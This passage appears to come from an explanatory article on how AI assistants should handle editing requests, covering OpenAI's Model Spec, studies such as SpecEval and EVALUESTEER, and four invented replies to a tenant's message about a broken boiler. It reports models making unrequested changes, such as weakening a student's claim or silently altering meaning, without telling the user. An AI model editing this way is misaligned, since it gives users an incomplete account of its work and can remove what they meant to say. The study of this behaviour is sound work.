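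OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and honesty about what a model can do. The notes list no change to the rules on edits or clarifying questions.

### How far do the models follow this?

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. OpenAI also acknowledges there that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes, partly because training can teach things nobody intended.

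When Abdulhai and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to revise an essay for grammar, it also weakened the student's prediction about car insurance, which breaks the rule against unrequested changes. GPT-5.4 replaced ordinary wording in van Nuenen's stories when asked only to rewrite them. In Wen and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 usually neither asked about missing details nor stated an assumption, though it was running inside a research agent, not ChatGPT.

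Anthropic and Google have also published descriptions of how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025) turned the three companies' documents into 2,360 test prompts and used model judges to score 16 models' responses. Editing is a small part of these documents, so a model could score well overall and still rewrite too much.

We know less about how people feel when an assistant asks them questions. Wen and colleagues' agents had nobody to answer their questions, and Laban and Hayashi's users were simulated. OpenAI's product decisions suggest that many users are impatient. It promoted GPT-5.4 as needing "less back and forth", and in January 2026 it reduced an earlier model's default thinking time after observing that users preferred faster responses. We can't tell from either decision whether people mind a short question that clearly improves the result. GPT-5.4 can also show its plan while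 it works, so users can correct its assumptions without waiting for a finished draft.

### Can models follow a stated preference?

An assistant that already knew Ana's preferences would have less to guess. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models and model judges can use such information in *EVALUESTEER*. They created 288 imaginary users, each with four style preferences (length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth) and about 200 statements of values based on a large international survey. Six models then chose which of two answers a given user would prefer.

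With the full profile, even the best model chose correctly less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant preferences, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the researchers kept only the conversations in which GPT-4.1 had chosen perfectly from those alone. The gap still suggests that models can apply a preference when they see only the relevant ones but often fail to find it in a long profile, much as they missed requirements in Yang and colleagues' long prompts.

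Without a profile, the models generally favoured longer, colder and harder-to-read answers, though Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise ones. The preference for harder text is more consistent with models' use of longer words in their edits than Bharadwaj and colleagues' results on jargon were.

When one answer matched a user's style preferences and the other matched their values, the models chose the style match more often, by about 33 percentage points. The models were choosing between answers on topics such as religion and family, so the comparison with editing is loose. But it would be a problem for Ana if a saved preference for a friendly tone outweighed the complaint she was trying to make.

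ChatGPT now has a menu for setting its general style, including its warmth and emoji use. This saves people from repeating themselves, but a tone that Ana likes in her own chats may be wrong for a message to her landlord. Stating the preference in the request also only partly works. In van Nuenen's study, asking models to preserve the author's voice removed about a third of the changes.

### Four replies to Ana

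Here is how an assistant might handle Ana's message in each of the four ways. The replies are invented. If it guesses silently, she might get only this:

> Dear Mr Doyle, I am writing to follow up on the boiler, which has now been out of service for nine days. I understand that Tuesday's visit may have been delayed. As my daughter has since developed a cough, I would appreciate an update at your earliest convenience. Kind regards, Ana

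Ana gets this rewrite fastest but has to check it most carefully. It leaves out the broken promise, and "has since developed" means that the cough started after the boiler failed, which she never said. She will notice these changes only if she compares the two versions line by line.

If the assistant states its assumption, it might begin, "I've assumed you want the repair done quickly and would like to stay on good terms with Mr Doyle." Then:

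> Hi Mr Doyle, the boiler still isn't working. It's been nine days, and my daughter has a cough. You said someone would come on Tuesday, but nobody did. Could you let me know today when the engineer will be here? Thanks, Ana

Ana has one more sentence to read, and she can see at once whether the assumption is wrong. If it is, she needs another round, and this version may still influence the next one. The sentence also covers only what the assistant chose to mention, which leaves out that the apology is gone and that she is now asking for an answer today.

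If the assistant asks first, a good question would be, "Do you just want the boiler fixed, or might you also need this message as evidence later, for example to claim some rent back?" Ana has to think and type a reply before she gets anything, which is annoying if she is cold and it is late at night. But the question may also help her, since she may not have thought about evidence.

The smallest useful edit would look like this:

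> Hi Mr Doyle, sorry to bother you again, but the boiler is still not working. It's nine days now and my daughter has a cough. You said someone would come Tuesday and nobody did. I know you're busy. Can you let me know what is happening, please? Thanks, Ana

Below it, the assistant could write, "I only fixed the punctuation and split the first sentence. You might also ask for a date, because right now he can reply without giving one." Ana can check the changes in a few seconds, and everything she said is still there. But the message is hardly more effective than before unless she takes up the suggestion, and if she wanted a complete rewrite, she has to ask again.

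For a message this short, the small edit with one suggestion seems the best place to start, because Ana can ask for more in a few words, while a change she isn't told about could remove her complaint. With a 20-page report, the assistant should ask who will read it before changing anything. Few people will check a rewrite of that length against the original, and correcting the punctuation won't help much if the report is written for the wrong reader.
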